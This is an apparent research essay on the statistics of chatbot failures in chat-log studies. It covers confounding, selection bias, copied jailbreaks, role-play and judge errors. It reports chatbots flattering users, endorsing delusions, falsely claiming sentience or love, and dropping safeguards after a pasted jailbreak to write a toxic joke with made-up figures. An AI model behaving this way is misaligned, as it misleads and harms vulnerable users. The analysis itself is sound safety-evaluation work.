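The topic of conversation is another possible common cause. At least moderate disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software. People in crisis presumably talk about their relationships more than about software, so topic may explain some of the association with vulnerability. Even a calm person who asks whether her boyfriend is manipulative gives the chatbot an opportunity to label him based only on her account.

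Other errors would make vulnerability look less important than it is. Sharma and colleagues saw only single transcripts, so they would count a suicidal man who spends an evening asking about car insurance as not vulnerable. OpenAI's estimates suggest that this is common: 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. If those users write as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows a sign, and if they write ten times as many, about one in 70 does. Most of their messages therefore look ordinary, and any failures in those conversations would be attributed to users classed as not vulnerable.

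Removing malicious users prevents people who are deliberately seeking harmful output from being mistaken for vulnerable ones. But it also excludes people who are both malicious and vulnerable, such as a desperate man who asks how to hurt his brother-in-law.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues also rated more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Vulnerability and disempowerment potential both increased, as one would expect if the share of vulnerable users had grown. The researchers point out that users may instead have become more willing to disclose their troubles, or that different people may have started giving feedback. A change in topics does not fully explain the increase, because disempowerment potential also rose within the riskiest topics.

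The same study offers some evidence of a loop. The researchers grouped similar conversations and had a model summarise each group. In most groups with reality distortion potential, it escalated as the conversation went on, with users building on each validation. Distortion of values and actions was more often stable, as users made one request after another. Anthropic describes the overall pattern as a feedback loop between the user and Claude. The stable conversations fit a simpler explanation, that some people keep asking and the chatbot keeps obliging. The escalating ones fit a loop better, but a user whose mania was worsening overnight would also show escalation, whatever the chatbot wrote. Distinguishing between these explanations requires holding the user's messages fixed, as a replay test does.

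### What the 19 logs add

The smaller study contains direct signs of vulnerability. Sixteen of the 19 participants wrote at least five messages about feeling isolated. Fifteen wrote at least five that the labelling model classified as naming a mental disorder of their own, either diagnosed by a doctor or self-suspected. Human raters agreed with nine out of ten of the isolation labels they checked but only six out of ten of the disorder labels. The figure of 15 out of 19 is also hard to interpret without a comparison group, because many healthy people would mention a bout of depression five times over tens of thousands of messages.

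Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, and 15 of the participants expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. After a participant did so, the odds that the chatbot would also express romantic interest within the next three messages were 7.4 times the baseline odds. The corresponding figure for sentience claims was 3.9.

This baseline also pools all the participants, so the 7.4 reflects both the effect of a romantic message and the kind of person who writes one. Suppose two participants, Anna and Ben, each contribute half of the messages. Anna often writes romantic messages, and her chatbot expresses romantic interest in 90% of three-message stretches, whatever she has just written. Ben never writes romantic messages, and his chatbot expresses romantic interest in 10% of stretches. Across both logs, the rate is 50%, which gives odds of 1. After a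 romantic message, which can only be Anna's, the rate is 90%, which gives odds of 9. The odds ratio is therefore 9, even though Anna's romantic messages have no effect on whether her chatbot expresses romantic interest.

Moore and colleagues calculate the baseline as if messages were independent, and they note that this probably overstates the baseline and so understates the difference. In this example, their formula would raise the baseline from 50% to about 63% and reduce the odds ratio to about 5.2. That is still a large association, and it comes entirely from the difference between Anna and Ben. The real figure of 7.4 surely includes some direct effect, since a declaration of love tends to prompt one in return, but a pooled baseline can't show how much. Separate baselines for Anna and Ben would remove the problem in this example. In the real logs, the two biggest contributors supplied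 nearly half of all messages.

One result in the same analysis counts against treating vulnerable users as a single high-rate group. In the three messages after a romantic one, the odds that the participant would express a delusion were 0.4 times the baseline. Moore and colleagues also noticed two groups among participants who believed in sentient chatbots: some formed platonic bonds and made fantastical discoveries with the chatbot, while others fell in love with it and engaged in erotic role-play. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports similar variety in cases that the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues reviewed, where people believed they had received a revelation about reality, thought the AI was sentient or divine, or became attached to it.

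If the groups are fairly distinct, vulnerability would produce some clusters and make others less likely. Romance and sentience claims would appear together because romantic users want a partner with feelings. Romance and theories of faster-than-light travel would appear together less often than expected by chance, because romantic users and amateur physicists are mostly different people. A single vulnerability score would hide this difference by combining the two groups.

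### Do the failures keep people talking?

Moore and colleagues also report that conversations continued for more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. If these failures prolonged conversations, they would create more opportunities for later failures.

The method can't establish that. For each behaviour, the researchers used a regression to predict the logarithm of the number of messages remaining in the conversation. The predictors were whether the current message showed the behaviour and what fraction of the conversation had passed.

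A message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages after it, and one halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50. Comparing messages at the same relative position therefore shows only that romantic messages appear in longer conversations, not that they made those conversations longer.

Differences between participants could again explain the link between romance and conversation length. Among participants with more than one conversation, each person's median length ranged from six messages to 196. If the people who had long conversations were also the romantic ones, the regression would find that romance predicts length even if romantic messages never prolonged a conversation. The regression has no term for the participant. The researchers did cluster their standard errors by participant, but this changes the margin of error, not the estimate. They present the result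 as a correlation and accept that romantic talk could be a cause or a result of heavy use.

A more informative comparison would take each person's conversations that reached, say, 50 messages and check whether those with a romantic message in the first 50 went on longer. Longer conversations would then no longer have more chances to be counted as romantic, and differences between people would be ruled out, though a person's mood could still differ between conversations.

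### Choosing people because they came to harm

Every participant in the Stanford study reported psychological harm. Many came from a support group, others had appeared in news stories, and the researchers left out logs without delusions. This selection was sensible for studying delusional spirals, but it makes the sample a poor source for learning which failures go together among users in general.

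Selecting people by an outcome can create an association between two of its causes, or hide one that exists. This is *Berkson's bias*, which the statistician Joseph Berkson described in hospital patients in the 1940s. Either of two diseases may put someone in hospital. A patient who doesn't have one of them must be there for another reason, often the other disease.

Suppose 10% of 10,000 users experience behaviour A, 10% experience behaviour B, and the two are independent. Researchers then study only the users who report harm. In the first scenario below, either behaviour alone harms a fair number of people. In the second, harm is rare unless both are present.

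| | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 900 | 900 | 8,100 | 1 |
| Share reporting harm, either behaviour sufficient | 20% | 10% | 10% | 1% | |
| Users in the study | 20 | 90 | 90 | 81 | 0.2 |
| Share reporting harm, combination needed | 50% | 5% | 5% | 1% | |
| Users in the study | 50 | 45 | 45 | 81 | 2 |

One study would find that the behaviours occur together less often than expected by chance, and the other would find that they occur together more often, even though both drew participants from the same population. Each finding would be correct for that study's own participants.

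The size of the distortion follows a simple rule. The odds ratio in the sample equals the odds ratio in the population multiplied by

(reporting rate with both × reporting rate with neither) / (reporting rate with only A × reporting rate with only B)

In the scenario where either behaviour is sufficient, this factor is (0.2 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.2. If the true odds ratio among users were 5, the sample would show an odds ratio of 1, meaning no association. Nobody knows the reporting rates for chatbot users, so the direction of the bias in the real logs is unknown.

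Leaving out people without delusions also leaves no users without endorsements to compare against. In all 19 logs, the chatbot endorsed delusions in at least five messages, so we can't tell from these logs whether people who receive sentience claims are more likely than others to receive endorsements. Adding more participants chosen in the same way wouldn't help.

However, the study selected people rather than individual conversations, and most of them also had conversations in which nothing went wrong. Comparing conversations from the same participant is therefore safer than comparing participants. Selection could still bias this comparison, because someone may have joined the study after flattery and delusion occurred together in one bad week, while someone whose failures were spread over the year may never have felt harmed or come forward. Logs from equally heavy users who report no harm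 would help address this bias, and would also show whether distress and isolation are as unusual among the harmed participants as they seem.

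## What do adversarial users contribute to the pattern?

Some users want a chatbot to fail. They may be curious, bored or seeking something it would normally refuse, and they often decide what to write before the conversation starts. Sharma and colleagues removed malicious users from their Claude.ai data, so their presence can't account for what that study found about vulnerability. Other collections of chat logs contain many such users.

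### One request, several failures

In an invented case, a man asks a chatbot for a vicious joke about his neighbour's religion, and it declines. He opens a new conversation and pastes in a *jailbreak* (a prompt written to defeat a model's safeguards) that he found online. It tells the chatbot to drop its rules and always sound certain. He asks for the joke again. The chatbot replies that it no longer has any restrictions, writes the joke and adds made-up crime figures to support it. This one reply is toxic, fulfils a request the chatbot had refused and makes false claims, because the man's messages pushed for all three.

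Most users are very unlikely to elicit any of the undesired behaviours, so even a few adversarial users can produce a large positive covariance between the behaviours. Part of the overlap comes from how the behaviours are defined, since a chatbot that writes a toxic joke on request has also failed to refuse.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) presents a million conversations with 25 models, collected on a free website between April and August 2023. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at least one message, from the user or the model, in 54,427 of them. The counts for its five categories (sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm) add up to 69,088, which is 14,661 more than the number of flagged conversations, because some conversations fall into several categories. If the categories were independent, the excess would be only about 1,500, so different kinds of toxic content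 clearly cluster. Some of this clustering must come from overlapping definitions, as a threat can count as both harassment and violence.

Users seem to start most of the toxic exchanges. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, read 500 highly toxic conversations from this dataset and traced what led to the most toxic message in each. Users had mostly demanded or provoked it, and the models were rarely toxic without prompting. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) likewise found that in conversations with companion chatbots, users were usually the first to write something extremely harmful, and the chatbots matched them only in later turns.

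Adversarial users also react to the chatbot's responses. Schneider and colleagues noticed that later turns were often less toxic, partly because users gave up after a refusal. A user whose first attempt works has a reason to stay and ask for more. The chatbot's first failure then leads to later ones through the user's reaction. This counts as within-conversation reinforcement, even though the user wanted all of the failures from the start. Blocking the first failure would prevent the others in that conversation, but the user might start a new conversation.

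### One text, many conversations

People copy jailbreaks from one another, which can greatly inflate the association between undesired behaviours. Suppose a log contains 10,000 conversations in which toxic text and false claims each appear 2% of the time, independently. Both appear in 4 conversations, each appears alone in 196, and neither appears in 9,604, so the odds ratio is 1. Then people paste a jailbreak that elicits both failures into 100 more conversations. The number with both rises to 104, and the odds ratio rises to 26. Counting the jailbreak only once would give an odds ratio of 1.25.

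All 100 copies of the jailbreak led to real failures, and a company that wants to know how often its chatbot fails should count them. But together they provide little more evidence that one failure leads to another than a single conversation would. Comparing users only with themselves wouldn't fully solve this, because the same person may paste in the jailbreak one day and ask for a recipe the next.

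Harmless scripts also distort the odds ratio. Adding 10,000 automated translation requests with no failures to the original log would raise the odds ratio from 1 to about 2, because the requests have the same effect as a large group of users with low failure rates.

Both kinds of copying are common in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Schneider and colleagues removed frequent duplicates and apparent templates from its 777,000 English conversations, which left only 295,000. One harmless prompt appeared almost 1,000 times. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) reports 6,403 user messages with jailbreak phrases but only 2,199 distinct texts among them. A single template accounted for 191.

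### An audit of hostile users

Zeng and colleagues audited all 777,453 English conversations in the dataset for hostility from users, such as insults, threats and attempts to override the chatbot's rules. They didn't measure whether the chatbot failed, so their audit can't show directly how failures cluster. The conversations also date from 2023 and come from a site where people tested and compared models, so their rates of hostility may differ greatly from those of an ordinary chatbot in 2026.

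The researchers used two detectors on the same 1.5 million user messages. One is a word list, with patterns in eight categories that are meant to catch hostility towards the chatbot itself. The other is the dataset's own moderation labels, which mark toxic content regardless of its target. A polite request for a racist story can trigger the moderation labels but not the word list. An order to ignore all previous instructions usually triggers only the word list.

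The word list flagged 2.12% of user messages, and the moderation labels for harassment and hate flagged 1.10%. They overlapped on 3,240 messages, about nine times as many as expected by chance but only a tenth of those the word list flagged.

Many of the flags were wrong. A language model that checked samples classified about 40% of the word list's flags as genuine. Of the messages flagged only by the moderation labels, 8% had content aimed at the chatbot. After correcting for these errors, Zeng and colleagues estimate that users mistreated the chatbot in 0.90% of messages. The true figure could be much higher, since one of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four. All 29 came from a small part of the dataset, so they can't give a reliable rate.

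### What the first message measures

User hostility varied widely between models. By the moderation labels, users wrote something harassing or hateful in 0.54% of conversations with claude-1, an early Anthropic model, and in 7.21% of those with fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model. One possible explanation for this 13-fold difference is that some models provoke their users.

To test this, Zeng and colleagues separated the user's first message from the later ones. The user writes the first message before the chatbot has replied, so the chatbot's behaviour in that conversation can't have caused it. They call hostility in the first message *selection*, because it reflects who comes to the chatbot, and hostility after a reply *elicitation*.

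Zeng and colleagues compared first messages with messages after a reply using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across models divided by the mean. It was 1.14 for first messages and 0.44 for later ones. They conclude that most of the difference between models comes from the users each model attracts. If models differed mainly in how much they provoke people, one would expect the later messages to vary more.

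Copied prompts account for part of the gap, since a popular jailbreak that people paste into one model raises that model's first-message rate. Removing duplicate openings lowered the coefficient for first messages from 1.14 to 0.88, still twice the figure for later messages. It also reduced the ratio of the highest first-message rate to the lowest from 36 to about 15. The ratio of 36 was already uncertain because the lowest rate was based on only six flagged messages.

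Zheng and colleagues' counts, which cover all languages, show the users' side and the model's side separately.

| Model | Conversations | With a flagged user message | With a flagged reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 22.8% | 21.6% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 5.0% | 1.5% |

The two Vicuna models are closely related, but the larger one had seven times the rate of flagged user messages. Vicuna was the site's default, so the smaller model probably received most of the casual visitors, and a few heavy users or scripts may have favoured the larger one. Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-13B-chat received flagged messages at almost the same rate, but Vicuna-13B's replies were flagged far more often. The model therefore still largely determines how many of adversarial users' requests lead to failures.

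### When users know the model's reputation

The first message doesn't measure the user alone, because the model's past behaviour can influence it. Someone who has read that a certain model will write anything, or found this out in an earlier conversation, may choose the model for that reason and open with a hostile message.

Users may also adapt their prompts to the model. The same person might send a jailbreak to a model they expect to comply and an ordinary question to one they expect to refuse. Zeng and colleagues can't distinguish this behaviour from a difference in who uses each model.

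In the website's "battle" mode, users wrote to two randomly chosen models without seeing their names, so reputation couldn't affect the first message. If first-message hostility differed between models only outside the battles, the likely reason would be users' choice of model or the models' reputations. But the published data do not show which conversations were battles.

Hostility after a reply partly reflects the user rather than the model. Users who arrive hostile often stay hostile, so some of what Zeng and colleagues call elicitation would have happened with any model. They therefore treat first-message hostility as a lower bound on selection.

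Newer services also differ, but by less. *ShareChat* (2025) reports toxic content in about 3% to 4% of conversations on Perplexity and 11% to 13% on Grok, and attributes the difference to both how people use each service and how it is designed.

### Planned misuse and frustration

Some hostility develops during the conversation. Jailbreaks and other forms of pressure appeared in 1.14% of first messages, 0.53% of second messages and 0.74% of twelfth messages. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, insults, threats and swearing rose from 0.53% of second messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages. This rise can't come from calm users leaving early, because both figures cover the same conversations.

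Zeng and colleagues interpret this as planned misuse at the beginning and growing frustration later. If they are right, a fixed user propensity can't fully explain the pattern, because frustration builds during the conversation. However, most flags in the group that rose were for swearing, and only 11.5% of the swearing flags in the checked sample were genuine hostility towards the chatbot. Many false alarms came from material such as fiction, so a story that grew coarser over twelve messages could look like a user losing patience.

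### Does an apology provoke the next insult?

The audit also tests for a kind of feedback loop, in which the chatbot apologises and the user becomes more hostile. Zeng and colleagues examined 721,020 pairs of a chatbot reply and the user's next message. By the word list, 3.16% of messages after an apology were hostile, compared with 1.66% of the rest. After they adjusted for refusals, reply length and several other variables, the odds ratio for hostility after an apology was 1.56. With the moderation labels as the outcome, it was 2.19.

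They then added the *lagged outcome*, which is whether the user's previous message was hostile. The odds ratio fell from 1.56 to 1.25 with the word list and from 2.19 to 1.64 with the moderation labels. Much of the association therefore came from users who were hostile before the apology.

The rest may not be an effect of the apology either. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse, and 57% of the genuine apologies in a small sample came with a refusal or no real answer. A user who asks for something vile is likely to receive an apology and to write something vile next. Zeng and colleagues found a similar association when they left out replies with a refusal (1.62) or conversations with a jailbreak phrase (1.52), so obvious refusals and jailbreaks don't explain it. The association also appeared within 20 of the 23 models they could test. But a user with a difficult coding problem might get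 several apologies and several reasons to swear, even if a wrong answer without an apology would have annoyed him just as much. The researchers suspect that chatbots apologise to placate users when they should fix the problem, and say only an experiment could confirm it.

### What a lagged odds ratio of 26.6 means

When hostile messages were identified by the word list, the odds of a hostile message were 26.6 times as high if the user's previous message had also been hostile. With the moderation labels, they were 44.6 times as high. Readers could easily mistake either result for proof of a feedback loop.

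Differences between users can produce an association of this size on their own. Suppose 3% of users are hostile in 40% of their messages and everyone else is hostile in 0.6%, regardless of what happened earlier. About 1.8% of all messages are then hostile, as in the audit's pairs. A message is hostile 27% of the time after a hostile one and 1.3% of the time after a calm one, an odds ratio of about 28.

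Even if all users were identical, a feedback loop in which one hostile message raised the chance of another from 1.3% to 27% would produce the same figures. A combination of feedback and differences between users would also fit. The dataset has no user identifiers, so researchers can't look for the same people in other conversations.

The example with the hostile 3% also shows why adding the lagged outcome doesn't fully adjust for differences between users. These users are calm in most of their messages, but they still write more than half of the hostile messages that follow a calm one. Suppose they receive apologies in 15% of replies, everyone else receives them in 8%, and apologies have no effect. The odds ratio for apologies is then about 1.65 overall and still about 1.5 among users whose previous message was calm. The remaining odds ratio of 1.25 in the audit could therefore come entirely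 from differences between users.

Adjusting for the lagged outcome can also remove part of a real effect, if an earlier apology made the user hostile and he stayed hostile. So 1.25 is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true effect.

### Why the association reverses between models

Across models, the association between apologies and hostility was reversed. Models that apologised more tended to receive less hostility after their replies (correlation −0.47). This estimate, from 24 models, is uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.74 to −0.08).

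Both results can be true. One model might apologise in 20% of its replies, with users responding with hostility to 2% of its apologies and 1% of its other replies. A second model might apologise in only 5% of its replies, with users responding with hostility to 6% of its apologies and 3% of its other replies. For each model, hostility is twice as common after an apology, but overall it follows 1.2% of the first model's replies and about 3.2% of the second's. Anyone who compared only these overall rates might conclude that apologies calm people down. Inferring what happens within groups from a comparison between them is called the *ecological fallacy*.

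Zeng and colleagues suggest that the more apologetic models had better safety training, and so attracted calmer users and frustrated them less. If these models had attracted calmer users, those users' first messages should also have been less hostile, but the correlation between model apologies and hostility in first messages was only 0.05. Differences in how the models answered seem a more likely explanation for the pattern.

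The same mistake is possible with chatbot failures. Models that flatter more may also claim sentience more, or less, but neither pattern would show whether flattery leads to sentience claims within a conversation.

### How few accounts?

A small group of adversarial users could produce most of a cluster, so it matters how concentrated harmful requests are. The closest public evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studied about 573,000 of its English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Among users who asked for fiction, 2% produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. That is about 200 people at most, based on the researchers' estimate of the number of users from internet addresses.

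Automatic tools had labelled 94,870 of the conversations as toxic, and 67,744 of these were fiction, including much sexual role-play. Gupta and colleagues don't give the number of toxic conversations per user, but a minimum for the top 2% of users can be calculated from their other figures. Users outside the top 2% produced at most 39,000 fiction conversations in total. Even if all of those were toxic, the top 2% must have produced at least 28,700 toxic ones, which is 30% of all toxic conversations in the collection. If their fiction was toxic as often as everyone else's, their share would be at least 57%. Toxic fiction isn't necessarily adversarial, and many of these users may just have wanted a story.

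WildChat probably exaggerates the concentration. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later version of it with the records of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and found that WildChat overrepresents heavy users and contains many prompts that seem to come from scripts. It also found that individual Copilot users changed little over six months, and that differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as those changes. The paper didn't study harmful requests, but an explanation based on user propensity requires stable habits of this kind.

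Company reports confirm that the users of some accounts make several kinds of harmful request. Carrier Management (2026), a trade publication, describes a small set of accounts that OpenAI linked to China. Their users asked for information about people in the United States, sought advice on face-swapping software, and generated emails to American officials. These requests presumably served a common purpose, so one kind need not have led to another.

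Such reports can't show what share of all harmful requests comes from a few accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes groups that persistently test its safeguards, but the company chose these cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. The company also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported regions, and the total doesn't show how many harmful requests each account made. A company could settle the question by publishing the share of harmful requests that comes from the 1% of its accounts that make the most.

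## How does role-play change what counts as a failure?

Many of WildChat's heaviest users wanted stories, and one story can contain several undesired behaviours. For example, a man might ask a chatbot to play Mara, a ship's computer that has become conscious and fallen in love with the captain, whom he will play. In its first reply the chatbot could write, as Mara, that she loves him, that she felt something when he came aboard, and that the ship will pass Saturn by morning. A labelling model that took every line literally would mark romantic interest, a claim of sentience and a false statement about the world, even though the man had asked for this kind of reply.

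### One instruction, several behaviours

Companion apps usually set up a character with a text that the model reads before the conversation begins. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a research platform that works this way, with characters modelled on popular ones from Character.AI, a site where people create characters and chat with them. Each text described the character's traits, backstory and typical scenes. On a general chatbot, users write the text themselves. Gupta and colleagues quote a user who asked for a scene in which two video-game characters turn out to be evil, sadistic and extremely romantic towards each other. GPT-4 wrote a scene that included all of this.

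An instruction like this makes several behaviours more likely at once, and none of them depends on another happening first. If someone deleted Mara's declaration of love, the chatbot would probably still write about her feelings in the next reply, because the instruction would still be there. Sentience claims should then be about as common before the first declaration of love as after it, whereas a loop would make them more common afterwards. The test isn't conclusive, however, because a slow romance plot would also produce that rise.

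Role-play, like a pasted jailbreak, is a feature of the conversation more than of the user. The man's average rates of each behaviour would hide that all the failures happen on the evenings with Mara.

Role-play can also involve real escalation, in which one side's messages build on the other's. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a scene in which the companion app Replika, playing a character, introduces drugs by walking in with two beers and a bottle of cocaine. The user builds on this by writing that they have overdosed and died, and the chatbot carries on with the scene. One person interviewed by Deng and colleagues had wanted to vent, but a harsh character answered with increasingly toxic messages, which made the person angrier.

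### Fiction, harm and belief

Whether such replies are failures depends on how the user takes them, and partly on company policy. Replika offered erotic role-play to paying adults, removed it in early 2023 after users complained of unwanted advances, and restored it for some of them a month later. The same scene could therefore change from a feature to a failure and back within a few months.

Often the user and the chatbot both treat the exchange as fiction. When they do, a character's "I love you" is no more a false claim of feeling than an actor's line. Signs of shared fiction in a log include the user asking for a character near the start, actions written between asterisks, and the user changing the plot ("make her jealous instead"). The clearest sign is that the chatbot drops the character when the user asks a plain question.

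Output can be harmful even when the user asked for fiction. In one excerpt that Zhang and colleagues collected, a user wrote that they fell to the ground, and Replika's character shot them in the head and then described something worse. The user replied, "What???!!!!" In another, the character grabbed and kissed a user who was telling it to stop. Both excerpts contain asterisks, so asterisks don't show that an exchange is harmless. The sign that matters is the user's protest, which breaks the scene. The researchers also had the posts in which users shared their screenshots, and these posts sometimes recorded how the users felt.

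Some people in danger won't protest, though. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested chatbots with simulated users in crisis. When one of them, an elderly widow, reached the planning stage of her crisis, companion apps averaged 29.2 red-flagged behaviours per trial and general chatbots averaged 7.7. The worst result for any single app, 33.4, came from a Character.AI character called Bully. That isn't far above the companion-app average, so a hostile character probably explains little of the gap between companion apps and general chatbots. Choosing a character called Bully also doesn't mean that a user has agreed to such replies in a crisis.

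Finally, the user may come to believe the fiction, like the participant in the study by Moore and colleagues who went from sexual role-play to building what the chatbot called a "symbolic consciousness". The sign to look for is that the user takes a claim outside the story, by acting on it, telling a relative about it or bringing it up in a conversation about something else. A sincere question can be an early sign, but it is hard to interpret. After a Replika chatbot described feeling trapped inside a house, one user asked how self-aware it was, which could have been curiosity, worry or part of the game. A user can also start to believe the fiction partway through a conversation, so the same sentence may be fiction at message 10 and a harmful falsehood at message 400, and a single label for the whole conversation would miss the change.

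The log may not contain the instruction that created the character. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses transcripts donated by Replika and Character.AI users, which leave out the settings that users or platforms chose. A chatbot in such a log may seem to declare love unprompted even though the user picked a character described as a devoted wife.

### What companion-app logs show

Zhang and colleagues studied 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 Replika users, mostly screenshots that people posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. Two researchers labelled 2,000 excerpts and GPT-4o labelled the rest. About 29% contained harmful behaviour. Sexual misconduct made up 16% of the harmful excerpts and often arose from role-play. Physical aggression made up 8% and mostly took place in role-play. This is consistent with role-play raising the rates of both, but the researchers don't report how common either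 behaviour was outside role-play, so the size of any effect is unknown.

Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026), in *AICompanionBench*, took 2,123 excerpts from the same forum and used nearly the same definitions, but broadened the one for sexual behaviour. Zhang and colleagues counted sexual content mainly if the user objected, if a minor was involved or if the chatbot trivialised something like incest. Ren and colleagues also counted scenes that the user enjoyed. Among harmful excerpts in the eight categories that both studies used, sexual behaviour accounts for about 28% in the older study and about 61% in the newer one. The definition may explain only some of this gap, because Ren and colleagues also used language models to select their excerpts and drew them from partly different years.

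Both studies assigned each excerpt a single category, so they can't show which failures occur together in an excerpt. A scene that is both violent and sexual is counted under only one of those categories. The odds ratio between any two categories is therefore always zero, however often the two failures coincide.

Co-occurrence per user would be more informative, but none of these studies seems to report it. Zhang and colleagues' data link excerpts to users, but they include only about one harmful excerpt per user on average, and users chose what to post.

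Deng and colleagues had better data for this purpose, with 17,305 exchanges between characters and 102 people recorded on their platform over a week. But in their published table, they also put each exchange in one category and pooled the users within each of four groups, based on questionnaires about depression, loneliness and social anxiety.

That table shows that moderation software, with a check by two of the researchers, flagged 24% of exchanges in the psychologically healthy group but only 6% to 11% in the three more distressed groups. Nearly all the flags in the healthy group were for violence or harassment. Perhaps healthy people felt freer to play violent stories, or a few of the group's 57 members wrote most of the violence. The study also excluded people with serious mental health conditions. Still, on a role-play service, the choice of story may matter more than the user's distress.

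### How much overlap could fiction produce?

WildChat provides a rough estimate for a general chatbot. Gupta and colleagues classed 34% of its English conversations as requests for fiction, which includes stories and fan fiction as well as role-play. The share fell to 7.1% when they counted only one conversation per user, so the 34% mostly reflects heavy users. The heaviest user started nearly the same story thousands of times over several months.

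Fiction had much higher rates of two labels than other conversations did.

| | Fiction | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 195,271 | 378,182 |
| Sexually explicit | 26.7% | 1.5% |
| Toxic | 34.7% | 7.2% |

About 9,500 conversations would have both labels if the labels were independent across the whole collection, compared with about 18,500 if they were independent within fiction and within the rest, so fiction alone could nearly double the overlap. The real overlap must be even larger, because one of the tools behind the toxic label also flags sexual content. Both labels describe the user's messages as well as the chatbot's, so these figures estimate how often the two kinds of content occur together, not how often the chatbot's failures do.

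Repeating the calculation for each user would be difficult because WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, which several people may share and which may change when someone changes location. Hicke and Tomlinson tried to reduce this problem in a later version of the data by dropping every address with more than 161 conversations. That is sensible, but it would probably also remove the heavy users who write most of the fiction, one of whom had more than 900 conversations.

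### When one judge misreads fiction

In the cases so far, the labels were correct even where the behaviour was harmless. A labelling model may also mislabel fiction as sincere. If the same model labels every behaviour, its errors will fall in the same conversations and look like co-occurrence.

Ren and colleagues tested 20 language models as judges of harm in their Replika excerpts. Some of the models marked a harmless scene as physical aggression. In the scene, a crowd drags the user's character away as a sacrifice while Replika's character slips off unseen. Of the 465 excerpts that the human annotator considered harmless, individual models marked from 3% to 90% as harmful, and 13 of the 20 models marked more than 20%.

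These rates are probably too high for ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose excerpts that several models had already flagged. The human labels aren't fully independent either, because the only annotator revised them after seeing the models' answers.

Suppose that a log contains 100,000 conversations, 10% of them role-play, and that the chatbot never shows behaviour A or behaviour B. The judge wrongly marks each behaviour in 20% of role-play conversations and 1% of the others. If its mistakes about A and B are independent, it marks both in 4% of role-play conversations. But a judge that takes a love scene as sincere may mark romantic interest and a sentience claim for the same reason. In the second version below, the judge still marks each behaviour in 20% of role-play conversations, but it marks both in 10%.

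| Conversations | Both marked | Only A | Only B | Neither | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, separate mistakes | 400 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 1 |
| Role-play, shared mistakes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 7 |
| Other | 9 | 891 | 891 | 88,209 | 1 |
| All, separate mistakes | 409 | 2,491 | 2,491 | 94,609 | 6.2 |
| All, shared mistakes | 1,009 | 1,891 | 1,891 | 95,209 | 27 |

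If the mistakes are separate, the counts and the odds ratio of 6.2 are the same as in the earlier example with two kinds of user, but this log contains no failures. If the mistakes are shared, the odds ratio is 27, and the association remains when only role-play conversations are considered.

The judge would also pass an ordinary accuracy check. Its false alarm rate for each behaviour is only 2.9% over the whole log, because most conversations aren't role-play.

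### Better labels

One remedy is to have a different judge mark each behaviour, without seeing the other's marks. This stops one misreading from affecting both marks only if the judges misread different stories, and they may misread the same ones. In Zeng and colleagues' audit, only 35% of the messages that the two very different detectors both flagged as hostile were aimed at the chatbot, and most of the others were obscene erotica and role-play. Ren and colleagues' 20 sets of labels could show how often two models make the same mistake, but the paper gives only each model's own error rates.

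The judge with the fewest false alarms also misclassifies many harmful excerpts. The model with the 3% rate, a small version of Qwen3, classified only 53% of all excerpts correctly, so it must have put only about 41% of the harmful ones in the right category.

Another remedy is to label fictional framing and measure the association separately inside and outside fiction. Gupta and colleagues' classifier suggests that this is feasible. In 300 conversations that the researchers also read, 97% of those it labelled as fiction were fiction, and it identified 94% of the fiction. But if a label misses 6% of the role-play in the example with separate mistakes, 600 role-play conversations are counted as non-fiction, and the odds ratio outside fiction rises from 1 to 3. It could rise further if the same model also supplied the fiction label, since a model that misclassifies a story as sincere will also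 fail to label it as fiction.

The classifier also used only the first three exchanges of each conversation, so it would miss role-play that began later and couldn't detect whether the user still saw the story as fiction by the end. Labelling each message as role-play or not, with a separate label for when the user steps out of the scene, would handle both problems.

Human reviewers can measure the remaining errors if they concentrate on role-play. A random sample of 500 conversations from the example would include only about 50 with role-play. About two of those would be wrongly marked for both behaviours if the mistakes were independent, and about five if they were shared, which is too small a difference to rely on. With 250 role-play conversations, the numbers would be about 10 and 25. Reviewers need to judge both behaviours in the same conversation, because they can't tell from separate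 error rates whether the mistakes coincide.

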